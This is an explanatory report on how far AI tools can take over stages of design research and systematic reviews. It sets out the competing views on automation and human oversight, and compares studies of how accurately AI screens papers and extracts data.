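# Human oversight of AI-assisted design research: which stages can be automated and which need expert judgement

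## Evidence-based design and the research it depends on

Evidence-based design means basing design decisions on research findings instead of taste, habit or the views of the most senior person. The term developed in hospital architecture. In 1984 Roger Ulrich published a study that linked the view from a patient's window to recovery after surgery, and other researchers then studied how other features of hospital buildings affect the people in them. Industrial designers had already been working in a similar way. Bruce Archer, an engineer at the Royal College of Art in London, led a team that used systematic analysis and field trials to design what became the standard British hospital bed. The term is used here in its wider sense, which covers products and services as well as buildings. The evidence can come from published studies or from a team's own research for a single project.

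Discovery is project research done before a design exists, to learn what people need and what is already known. Testing is research that checks a design. In software companies, user experience (UX) researchers do most of this work. *The Emerging Use of GenAI for UX Research in Software Development* (Candello, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) lists interviews, diary studies and fieldwork among the early methods, and usability tests and expert inspections among the later ones. Interviews are the most common method. In *The State of Research Strategy* (2025), a survey of 485 researchers by User Interviews, a company that recruits study participants, 92% of respondents used interviews, compared with 73% for usability testing and 72% for surveys.

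### One project from question to decision

Suppose a hospital wants to redesign the website where patients book and change outpatient appointments. Too many patients miss their appointments, and the managers suspect the calendar page is confusing.

The team first has to frame a research question and plan how to answer it. If it asks "How can we make the calendar clearer?", it accepts the managers' diagnosis without testing it. Asking "Why do patients miss appointments?" leaves room for other causes, such as patients having to phone during working hours to move an appointment. If the phone line is the real problem, a team that starts with the first question can do all its later work flawlessly and produce a clearer calendar without reducing missed appointments. In Adobe's *Can AI strengthen research without compromising quality?*, two researchers say that when a language model, the kind of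 AI system behind ChatGPT, drafts a study plan, an expert still has to check that the questions reflect what users need and not what managers assume.

The next stage is reading published research. Other hospitals have tried text reminders and online booking, and some have published the results. The team summarises what they found and how far to believe it. If the team misses a study, it may pay for research that somebody has already done. Misreading a study can be worse, because a figure for how much reminders cut missed appointments goes straight into the budget request, and nobody looks it up again. Many teams skip this stage. User Interviews found that 71% of respondents in organisations with 100 or more dedicated researchers did literature reviews, compared with only 32% in organisations with none.

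Then the team interviews, say, twelve patients, and records and transcribes the conversations. Mistakes here are hard to repair. If the team recruits only through the website, it misses the patients who gave up on the website. If the interviewer asks "Would a reminder be useful?", most people will politely agree, and careful analysis can't turn that agreement into evidence. Recruiting is also slow, which explains the appeal of simulated participants, known in the trade as synthetic users. These are language models prompted to answer or act as patients would.

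Twelve hour-long interviews produce a few hundred pages of transcript, which researchers usually begin to analyse by coding. A code is a short label for what a passage is about. For example, a patient's story of ringing three times and hanging up might get the code "phone line busy". The agreed list of codes is the codebook. A theme is a broader pattern that the researcher builds from coded passages, such as patients holding on to appointments they cannot keep because they fear losing their place in the queue. Thematic analysis is the family of methods that work this way, and synthesis is the wider job of turning all the collected material into findings that designers can use to make decisions.

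The design agency Stby divides the work between fieldwork and final report into four tasks. *Collaborating with AI as a Team Member in Qualitative Research Analysis* (Barnard, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists them as processing the data, identifying themes, developing insights and referencing the evidence. The work often moves back and forth between these tasks. Referencing is important because, when a report presents one talkative patient's complaint as what "patients want", readers can discover this only if the report points to the passages behind the claim.

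Once the team has its findings, it generates ideas, such as a button for moving an appointment, a text message that patients can answer, or a waiting list that fills cancelled slots. The team needs a range of candidate designs that differ from one another. A narrow range is easy to miss because the test that follows will still produce a winner, even though that winner is only the best of a poor set.

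In a usability test, a researcher watches people like the intended users try set tasks with the design, and notes where they hesitate or fail. Experts can also inspect the screens against a list of design principles, a method called heuristic evaluation. Both methods produce a list of problems, ideally with an estimate of how serious each one is. If a hospital's testers miss that patients close the page before their cancellation goes through, the hospital launches a website that causes missed appointments. If they report a problem that isn't there, developers spend weeks on an unnecessary fix.

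Finally, someone decides what to build, weighing the findings against cost, law and the workload of the clerks who answer the phones. That decision may commit the hospital for years. The people making it have usually seen a dozen slides and none of the transcripts, so they can't easily tell a mistake made at any earlier stage from a sound finding.

Real projects are less orderly than this. Teams interview again after testing, or reframe the question halfway through. But the order explains why an early mistake tends to do more harm than the same mistake made later.

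### Which work has a right answer

Some of the output in the hospital project can be checked against a right answer. Anyone with the recording can correct the transcript. The figure for text reminders can be checked against the published paper, and a quotation in the report can be checked against its source.

Some design research output has no single correct answer. Two competent researchers can read the same transcripts and find different themes without either making a mistake. They can also disagree about which question to ask, which ideas deserve a prototype and whether the evidence justifies the cost of building.

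A single stage often involves both matters of fact and matters of judgement. In testing, researchers can observe whether a patient managed to cancel the appointment, but they have to judge how serious it is that she needed four minutes. In synthesis, anyone can count how many patients mentioned the phone line, but what it means to them is open to argument.

Any claim about an AI system's accuracy depends on a reference standard, the set of answers that researchers treat as correct. For a transcript, the standard is what the speaker said. For codes, it is usually the codes that particular people assigned, so "accurate" means "agrees with those people". Researchers often report such agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be very high when the categories are clear-cut. In *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product,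 Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026), two people sorted software tools by function and reached a kappa of 0.937. A patient's reasons for staying away from a clinic are much less clear-cut, and where human coders disagree with each other, an AI system's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it is right.

Practitioners say people are needed mostly for judgement. In *AI becomes baseline, judgment becomes the edge* (2026), Maze, a company that sells research software, reports on a survey of nearly 500 people, of whom 82% called human judgement essential for interpreting nuance and emotion, and 76% for framing the right questions. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, the usability consultant Nielsen (2026) expects AI to master UX tasks sooner when the results are easier to verify. The dispute over what to automate is mostly about whether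 judgement work should stay with people.

People who hand work over to AI also have to worry about over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, or missing what the AI missed, because they trusted it. Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose a language model summarises the twelve interviews and leaves out the two patients who could not read the English-language letters. A reviewer could compare every line of the summary with the transcripts, find every line true and approve it without noticing that the two patients are missing. Experimenters have measured how often people make these mistakes.

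### How widely design researchers use AI

The share of researchers using AI in their work rose from 20% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, according to User Interviews' *The State of User Research* (2024). It reached 80% in the company's 2025 survey, as reported in *The State of Research Operations* (2025). In that survey, 91% were also concerned about the accuracy of the output, so this concern isn't stopping most researchers from using AI.

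The most detailed figures on tasks come from Condens' *AI in User Research Analysis*. Condens sells software for analysing research, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it reports complaints openly. It surveyed 332 practitioners, 63% of them researchers, and found that 91% used AI in some form in their analysis. More than 81% of respondents used it for each of the five most common tasks: answering specific questions about the data, summarising sessions, synthesising insights, finding patterns and clustering similar insights. Transcription followed at 79%.

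It is a little surprising that transcription trails synthesis, because transcription is the task with the clearest right answer and synthesis is the one where experts differ most. A large majority already let AI take at least a first pass at the interpretive work, despite what practitioners tell Maze about the need for human judgement. For this work, 73% of the Condens respondents relied on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and only 47% used software built for research.

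In the Condens survey, 61% of respondents reported reviewing every AI output thoroughly, 36% spot-checked against the raw data, and 12% had no process for validating output. AI made analysis significantly faster according to 71% of respondents, and the same share said that validating its output still took significant time. Among researchers, 68% said they reviewed everything thoroughly, compared with only 32% of product managers, who were far happier with the results. Candello and colleagues heard much the same in interviews with 21 UX researchers, product managers and designers. The researchers had limited trust in AI-generated results, while the product managers often overestimated what AI could do. All of these findings are self-reported, and people who sincerely believe they review everything thoroughly may still be missing things.

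The headline percentages warrant some caution, since all three companies sell products to the kind of people they surveyed. Maze's figure for use in at least some research projects was 69%, well below the other two companies' figures. Researchers made up only 44% of its sample, which may account for part of the gap. Maze describes its figure as a 19% increase on the previous year, which is a rise of 11 percentage points from the 58% in its *The Future of User Research Report 2025* (2025).

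The academic survey *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) offers a partial check. It asked 443 designers of various kinds about their most recent project, and 79.7% had used AI in at least one phase. The sample is biased because the survey spread through the researchers' contacts and online groups, and 47% of respondents were in Iran. The survey breaks down AI use by the four phases of the Double Diamond, a common model of the design process. About 72% of the designers used AI in Discover, the phase of research and open exploration, and 65% in Define, where a team settles on the problem. The share fell to 52% in Develop, which covers ideas and prototypes, and to 41% in Deliver, which includes testing. Among designers of screens and apps, the study's statistical model showed a steep drop from 87.2% in Define to 43.9% in Develop. In this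 sample, then, AI use was most common in the early phases, where a mistake has the most time to harm the project.

Designers who did not use AI were more likely than those who did to see little use in it (40.5% against 16.4%). This was the only barrier that clearly differed between the two groups. Concern about accuracy, for example, was similar in both.

Adoption of AI in design research has moved faster than research on how well it works. Many of the studies that compare AI with experts tested models older than those in use in late 2026, because running and publishing a study can easily take a year. Barnard and colleagues published their account of Stby's projects in January 2026, and the models in it were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations. Some of the problems the account describes were specific to one product at the time. For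 example, Google's NotebookLM did not accept video files, so one team member spent considerable time joining clips, exporting the sound and transcribing it before AI could help. A poor result from an old model is weak evidence about a current one. Findings about how people check AI work probably stay valid longer, because people's habits don't change with each new model.

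## Three views on how much of the research to hand to AI

Most researchers already use AI in their work, so the debate is now mostly about how much to hand over. Some would automate most of the research. Others would divide it task by task and keep a person responsible for the result. A third group would keep AI out of interpretation altogether. Few people fit one camp perfectly, and several writers who argue for one view concede points to another.

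### Automate most of it

Supporters of automation argue that many decisions are made with little research. Many organisations without dedicated researchers already skip the literature review, for example. Suppose the hospital needs two months to recruit patients, interview them and analyse the transcripts, but its managers must set the website's budget in three weeks. Without AI, they would decide with no research, so an AI system doesn't have to be as good as an expert to be worth using.

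The time needed for analysis also limits how many people a study can include. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, points to researchers at Arizona State and Penn State universities who used AI to help analyse 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's group discussions. They estimated that two research assistants would have needed most of an academic year to do the job by hand. Few teams have that much time, and Goh argues that much of what patients, workers and migrants go through therefore stays invisible. He founded AILYZE, which sells AI analysis of qualitative data, so he would profit if more teams used AI for this work.

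People also make errors. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which people working alone missed 13% of the relevant studies when screening abstracts. People reading long transcripts get tired and pay attention selectively. A fair test would compare AI with the overworked analyst a project actually has rather than an ideal one.

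Models also keep improving. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which newer model versions agreed more closely with human coders than older versions did. If that continues, a team that designs its process around today's weaknesses will soon have to redesign it.

The most committed holders of this view build or sell the systems. They include the makers of otto-SR, which automates most steps of a review of published studies; companies whose AI systems interview participants; and firms such as Synthetic Users that sell simulated participants. Friedman, who sells UX courses, opposes simulated participants but describes their promise fairly. Friedman's *How To Argue Against AI-First Research* grants that research with them is fast, cheap and easy to repeat, needs no recruiting and can run thousands of AI personas at once.

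*Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by the review-software company Nested Knowledge to its own products, cites an independent 2025 evaluation that found time savings of about 85% across the whole workflow and recall (the share of relevant studies that a system finds) above 90%. The implied miss rate of under 10% is lower than the lone reviewer's 13%, but the two figures come from different reviews and probably don't measure quite the same task.

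Friedman rejects the argument's premise that AI user research is better than nothing. He says it creates an illusion of customer experiences that never happened. This objection is serious because managers who know they have no evidence may launch the new website cautiously, with a way to reverse the change, but may not bother if 300 simulated patients have approved it. Goh stops well short of full automation. He says the researchers he works with don't expect AI to make meaning for them.

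### Divide the work by task, under human oversight

The idea of dividing work between people and machines by task is much older than language models. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which used air traffic control as an example. They split work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each function can be automated to a different level, so a system can gather all the information itself and still leave the choice to a person.

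They used a ten-point scale for the levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

A system's designer picks a level of automation by first asking how it would affect the people who work with it. They may lose track of what is happening, stop checking, or forget how to do the job themselves. The designer then asks how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high automation of information gathering and analysis where the machine is reliable, but wanted a person to make high-risk decisions.

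In the hospital project, this could mean that AI transcribes and codes the interviews while people decide what to build. The scheme fits design research imperfectly, though. Software is doing analysis both when it projects an aircraft's path and when it turns twelve interviews into five themes. Controllers can see within minutes whether the projection was right, but nobody can check the themes that quickly. Those themes also determine most of what the managers will hear about their patients, so a person who then picks a design has less control than the scheme suggests.

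The most detailed rules of this kind come from people who review published research. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint statement written by Flemyng and colleagues. Cochrane, the best known of the four, publishes reviews of health research. The statement lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for everything in the review, including the decision to use AI. They must report any use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or how far to trust it, but usually don't need to mention help with spelling.

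Flemyng and colleagues treat using AI as a trade-off, like others that reviewers make when time is short. They say review authors should consider who will use the review, how much error those readers can tolerate and what could reduce the risk. The 13% figure comes up in this context. If only one person has time to screen the abstracts, AI could act as a second reviewer and catch some of what the person misses, although someone could also use the same figure to argue for replacing the person.

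Behind the statement stands RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors that first appeared in September 2024. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, presented the updated version in April 2026. It consists of three papers, on recommended practice, on building and evaluating tools, and on choosing and using them. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, lists the five grades that RAISE gives to uses of AI:

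- acceptable, with a brief disclosure
- acceptable if people verify the output
- acceptable if the authors validate the tool within their own review
- exploratory and supplementary only
- not acceptable

The general advice for all tools based on language models is currently to "proceed with mitigations", which means either checking the outputs (verification) or testing the tool within the review at hand (validation). People should verify the outputs when AI has drafted text or helped to word the research question. If a tool does well enough in validation, the authors can use its output without checking every item.

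Nested Knowledge summarises the advice stage by stage, and warns that the summary is incomplete and reflects only the company's own interpretation.

| Stage of a review | Use of AI under RAISE, as Nested Knowledge reads it |
|---|---|
| Searching for studies | For scoping, or to supplement a traditional search |
| Screening studies | After validation within the review |
| Extracting data | With human review of the output and an evaluation in the subject concerned |
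| Appraising the quality of studies | To supplement human appraisal, after validation within the review |
| Qualitative synthesis | To suggest codes, which a person validates; people do the synthesis |
| Quantitative synthesis | Language models not acceptable for combining results across studies |
| Writing text | Best for summarising single elements of one study |

The restrictions are tighter for combining material than for finding and extracting it. Thomas and Hair devote a slide to the sentence "Summarisation is not synthesis". To synthesise studies, a reviewer has to check whether they can validly be combined and whether the result would hold under a different analysis. A language model that summarises ten papers does neither. A design team that pastes twelve transcripts into a chatbot and asks for the key findings may be mistaking a summary for a synthesis.

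Flemyng writes that authors meet the requirement for human oversight if they take responsibility for the tool, justify it and report it. This is a looser requirement than having a person read every output. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a tool that screens abstracts for a review that will inform national policy. If the tool performs well enough, it could make the decisions itself, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. That is roughly level 7 on the ten-point scale. For screening, this view can therefore permit nearly as much automation as the first, provided somebody has tested the tool.

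Flemyng says there is no agreement on how well a tool has to perform. CESAR, a Cochrane study that tests tools in about 15 review updates, set its own limits in advance. The researchers stop using a screening tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is below 95%. A lone human who misses 13% of the relevant studies would meet the first limit but, given enough data, fail the second, so CESAR's standard for a tool is higher than what many rapid reviews get from a person.

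The four organisations depend on readers trusting their reviews, so they have a reason to be cautious. Nine of the statement's 13 authors also wrote RAISE, so the organisations' endorsement of it isn't independent. One of the nine, James Thomas, designed the review software EPPI-Reviewer, according to the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026).

Design teams draw similar lines less formally. Microsoft Design's *AI that removes friction and elevates human insight in research ops* is an interview with Rodrigo Dalcin, who runs research operations at the financial company Wealthsimple, where staff who aren't researchers conduct the interviews. Dalcin has AI label the recordings on a schedule and draft reports from a debriefing, and he wants the interviewer to review the output. But he won't let AI conduct the interviews. A good interviewer sometimes holds an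 uncomfortable silence until the participant fills it, and he found that AI probed poorly in the sessions he tried. He is also wary of simulated participants. He bases these limits on his experience and his team's values, and he doesn't describe any test of the kind RAISE asks for.

### Keep interpretation human

Some qualitative researchers think that no amount of checking could make AI's interpretations valid. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) take this position in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries. Two of its five authors, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis, the method that the letter mainly defends.

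In reflexive analysis, the researcher creates themes by drawing on training, personal history and time spent with the people in the study, rather than finding them in the transcript. The analysis is called "reflexive" because the researcher has to keep examining how these influences shape the reading. For example, some patients hold on to appointments they can't keep. A researcher who has spent years on waiting lists may recognise fear in their stories where a colleague sees carelessness. Reflexive researchers would expect each analyst to say where their reading came from and argue for it, rather than average the two readings or ask which is accurate. Glessmer (2026) quotes proponents who "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate", because they hold that meaning is not fixed within the data.

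Two of the letter's grounds follow from this. The first is that a language model works by statistical prediction and has no life experience to draw on when reading a patient's story, so in the authors' view it cannot make meaning. The second is that research into human experience should remain a human practice. On this argument, a more capable model wouldn't help, because the research needs a person with a position in the world. The letter's abstract calls the use of generative AI in such approaches "not methodologically congruent". That is a judgement about whether the tool suits the method, so no error rate could overturn it.

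The letter's remaining objection is ethical. It argues that generative AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content out of it. Glessmer (2026) quotes the authors as explaining that this objection is less about method, but that they see all three objections as "interconnected". Goh, who disputes nearly everything else in the letter, agrees that these harms deserve serious attention and mentions workers in Kenya and the Philippines who do this filtering for poverty wages. The ethical objection would hold even if AI matched experts at every stage, but it applies to transcribing interviews as well as interpreting them, since both use electricity.

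*Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025), published in *Business & Society*, similarly argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge. In design, Friedman's case for real users partly overlaps with this view. He says real insight comes from the unexpected, such as a person who does the opposite of what they said. He would still let AI check afterwards whether the team missed anything in its interviews, which the letter's position would presumably rule out in a reflexive study.

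The stake of the letter's authors is mostly professional. By Goh's count, other works have cited Braun and Clarke's foundational paper nearly 300,000 times.

It is debatable how much design research the letter covers. Its title and abstract limit it to reflexive approaches, and a team that uses an agreed codebook to count how many patients tried the phone line isn't doing reflexive analysis. But De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes the line "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice" and reads the letter as a claim about all qualitative research. Most commercial design research can carry on as before under the narrow reading, but under the broad one the letter would rule out much of what respondents to the Condens survey do every week.

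### The replies

*Qualitative Inquiry*, which published the letter, also published at least three replies in February and March 2026. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any categorical ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that a ban would isolate qualitative researchers and stop their methods from developing. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm but denies that they justify rejecting every use. Greenhalgh distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis and wants the debate to focus on who has authority over the findings. *From bullshit to friction* agrees more with the letter, accepting that language models cannot do genuine reflexive analysis, but considers what a researcher might still gain from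 a dialogue with one.

Goh replies that AI can prompt researchers to be reflexive without being reflexive itself. In the study of schoolchildren's discussions, AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time. In one of the disagreements, the system counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed it, and they had to rethink what they meant by reasoning. The 96% figure is unlikely to persuade Braun and Clarke, because citing it as evidence means assuming that the experts' codes were right. The anecdote is a better argument, because reflexive researchers say they want to question their own assumptions. But a human colleague could have raised the same question. It also matters how often researchers rethink their views when AI disagrees with them, and how often they simply give in.

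De Paoli asks instead whether a person working with a language model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He follows Alan Turing, who set aside whether machines can think and proposed a test of whether people could tell a machine's answers from a human's. De Paoli tested his question on a dataset that AI had previously failed to analyse.

In an earlier paper, Jowsey and other colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot on five sets of published interviews. One set covered 21 practitioners and 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder. The researchers gave Copilot this whole set and used a single long prompt to request every phase of a thematic analysis. In September 2024 it returned eight themes, all about the parents. It invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

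In December 2025, De Paoli had OpenAI's GPT-4o code the interviews one at a time, then merge duplicate codes, then build themes. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. Most of the original researchers' themes roughly matched one of these, though De Paoli did the matching himself, mainly from the labels. When he ran both groups together, the model picked out 273 quotations, 20 of which also appear in the original paper.

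OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, four months before the Copilot test, so the better result probably came more from the procedure than from progress in models. De Paoli also blames the design of the earlier test. His rerun is good evidence that one prompt to Copilot is a poor measure of what a careful user can get. It doesn't refute the letter, whose main argument would hold even if the themes looked perfect.

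### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether a stage has a right answer. Where it does, as with a transcript or a figure copied from a paper, all sides could in principle agree on a test and accept the result. RAISE extends this to screening, where reviewers can compare a tool's choices with a reference standard. For themes, Braun and Clarke deny that a standard exists, so De Paoli's "close enough" is meaningless to them. Design teams can't rely entirely on that position, because the hospital has to build something and can then see whether patients miss fewer appointments. This is a late and noisy check on an interpretation, though academic researchers often have no such check.

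People who accept a standard can still disagree about whether AI matches experts. They disagree partly about whether to compare AI with a pair of careful reviewers, one tired analyst or no research at all, and partly about whose tests to believe. Flemyng lists performance claims that rest solely on developers' own studies as a reason not to use a tool. A design team that followed this rule would have to ignore much of what vendors tell it. Salgado and colleagues describe the academic results as inconsistent. In some comparisons AI output was comparable to human coding, but one study found that accuracy fell as documents got longer.

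The second view depends most on whether human review catches errors. If reviewers approve wrong output, verification offers little protection and RAISE must rely on validation, in which a team measures the tool's errors before relying on it. Supporters of automation can argue that a check which catches little only adds work. Friedman has a different concern, that once someone has planted an insight in your head, you easily see signs of it everywhere. A researcher who reads the AI's themes before the transcripts may therefore think the transcripts confirm those themes even when the themes are wrong.

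Supporters of automation expect old failures to stop occurring as models improve. The Copilot failure suggests that some can be avoided sooner, by using a similar model more carefully. Good results can also become outdated. Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers to record the model version and to ask whether a tool's performance can change over time. If a vendor replaces the model inside a screening tool in the autumn, a test that a team ran in the spring doesn't measure the new model's performance.

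## Reviewing published research with AI

A systematic review answers a question from published studies by following rules that the reviewers write in advance, so that others can repeat the work. The reviewers search databases, screen the results for relevance, extract data, judge the quality of each study and draw conclusions. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, cite an average of 67 weeks per review, far longer than most design projects can wait. But a hospital team that wants to know whether text reminders reduce missed appointments goes through the same steps faster and less strictly.

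Most of the evidence on AI available to design teams comes from other fields. Huotala and colleagues list 18 tests of AI screening published since 2023. Most come from software engineering and medicine, and none from design.

### Search

An AI search tool turns a question into keyword queries for several databases. It can also search by meaning, which helps when one hospital writes about "no-shows" and another about "non-attendance". Elicit, which sells such a tool, says the tool can gather up to 40,000 papers for a review and finds 95% of the relevant ones.

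The company produced that figure itself, and customers can't easily check it because nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers to compare with. Later steps use only what the search returned, so a study it misses is usually never recovered. This is a good reason to follow the RAISE advice and use AI search alongside a traditional search.

### Screening

Reviewers first screen titles and abstracts, then read the full text of the papers that remain. In earlier work, Huotala's team found that people spend about 89 seconds screening each paper. At that rate, screening 5,000 abstracts would take one person about three working weeks.

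Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a person or an AI system screens papers. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant papers that the screener keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects. Suppose the hospital team's search returns 1,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant. An AI system keeps 45 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 90%. It rejects 855 of the 950 irrelevant papers, so its specificity is also 90%. The team now has 140 papers to read, but only 45 of them are relevant, so the system's precision (the share of kept papers that are relevant) is 32%.

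The five relevant papers that the system rejected are a bigger problem than the 95 irrelevant ones that someone has to read, because nobody will look at the rejected papers again. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 papers, but a system that rejected every paper would be right about 950, because only 50 are relevant.

Some of the best screening figures come from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao and colleagues describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in 2025 and since revised. The system uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for data extraction, according to the project's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. On 32,357 records from five reviews, its sensitivity was 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Specificity was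 almost the same, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

The human figure that otto-SR is compared with looks low. Alongside its own full-text results, Elicit reports 98% sensitivity for pairs of human reviewers. Reviewers working alone reached 87% in the trial that the joint position statement cites. Otto-SR's lead therefore depends a good deal on which reviewers it is compared with.

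Huotala and colleagues found that newer models missed more relevant papers than older ones. They tested 15 models on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The eight recent models, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for the seven older ones. The newer models were often more selective. Three quarters of the papers that Claude Opus 4.7 kept were relevant, compared with about half for GPT-4o, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept only 38% of the relevant papers, while GPT-4o kept 64%.

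Most of the new models ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one, though the team found little gain from this in earlier tests. OpenAI has also released newer models since. *ReviewPilot* (2026), published the same month, describes a system that can screen papers with a GPT-6 model.

The share of relevant papers missed depended more on the review than on the model. On the full set of 34,528 papers, it ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. Some of this variation comes from the reviews' criteria. Models almost always agreed on whether a paper was in English, but barely more than chance on whether it was mainly about products other than software. A design team's criteria, such as "focuses on patients' experience of booking", are probably more like the second. Rewriting the vaguer criteria only slightly increased the share of relevant papers found.

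Better instructions helped more in *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), which tested 22 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on a review of 42,981 records. Asking a model to check each abstract against explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria, rather than asking generally whether it was relevant, raised a combined score, weighted towards sensitivity, by 28.8%. Zabaleta and Lin then had several models vote and picked a combination that missed no relevant records in their test sample. This combination cut human reading by about 90%.

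To check the vote on the remaining records, they read 500 of the 36,816 papers it had rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, the vote would have missed nearly 150 studies in total, while the review found 1,819, giving a sensitivity of roughly 92%. Two papers are too few to make that estimate reliable, but it is a useful warning about perfect scores on small samples.

Another way to avoid missing relevant papers is to reject very few papers overall. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year programme in which researchers tuned GPT-4 Turbo to do this when screening full texts. Its sensitivity was at least 99%, but its specificity was between 6% and 22%, so it passed most of the irrelevant papers on to the human reviewers.

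### Data extraction

Data extraction means copying facts, such as how many patients took part and how many appointments they missed, from each paper into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on this task in six ongoing reviews. It compared extraction by people alone with extraction by Claude (version 2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) that a person then verified. Adjudicators compared the results without knowing which method had produced which answer.

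The six reviews yielded 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. AI with a human check was accurate on 91.0% of them, and people alone on 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% of elements with AI and 2.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed items were the most common mistake with both methods. When either method did record a value, it was right about 99% of the time. The researchers had to use their own judgement to classify the errors. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently.

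This is good evidence for using AI with a checker. It doesn't show how accurate Claude was alone or how many of its mistakes the checkers caught, so a team can't use it to justify dropping the check. The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of the data elements, even though each was wrong on about a tenth, so they probably made most of their mistakes on different elements. A team with the resources to use both methods would catch more mistakes by comparing the results.

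The otto-SR preprint does measure AI extraction without a checker. On 4,495 data points from seven reviews, the system was 93.1% accurate and the human researchers 79.7%. These researchers again did worse than those in other studies. Gartlehner's reviewers were 89.0% accurate, so if the two tasks were equally hard, otto-SR would lead them by about four percentage points rather than 13.

In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) found much lower accuracy. They repeated a finished review of what advanced pancreatic cancer costs health systems, using the AI features of Nested Knowledge's review software. Mean extraction accuracy was about 73%, and no paper was extracted entirely correctly. Costs had the most wrong values, at 25%, possibly because papers report them so differently. Basic study characteristics had the lowest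 accuracy overall, at 63%. The software did not fabricate any data. The cost errors would worry the hospital team most, because those figures go into the budget request.

The poor result on study characteristics is unusual. Other tests find that AI does best on these facts and worst on details specific to the review. In the test closest to design research, Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, used GPT-4 on five studies of hospital infusion pumps that exchange data with patient records. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tried Elicit and GPT-4o on 30 papers. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested two newer models on eight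 studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients.

| Test | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues, GPT-4 | Study design: 100% | Interventions, outcomes and findings: 60% |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit | Study design: 100% | Data on the review's main outcome: 77% |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both correct | Author, year, journal and design: 100% | Details of the repeat operation: 69% |
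| Zabaleta and Lin, open-weight models | Publication year: 97% | Limitations of the study: 25%, for the strongest models |

Vivekanantha and colleagues hoped that when one model made a mistake, a second would get the answer right. They report in their abstract that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of 384 fields, but the counts in their results add up to 339 fields, or 88%. The models gave matching answers in 342 fields, but 27 of those answers were incomplete, and a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have accepted them.

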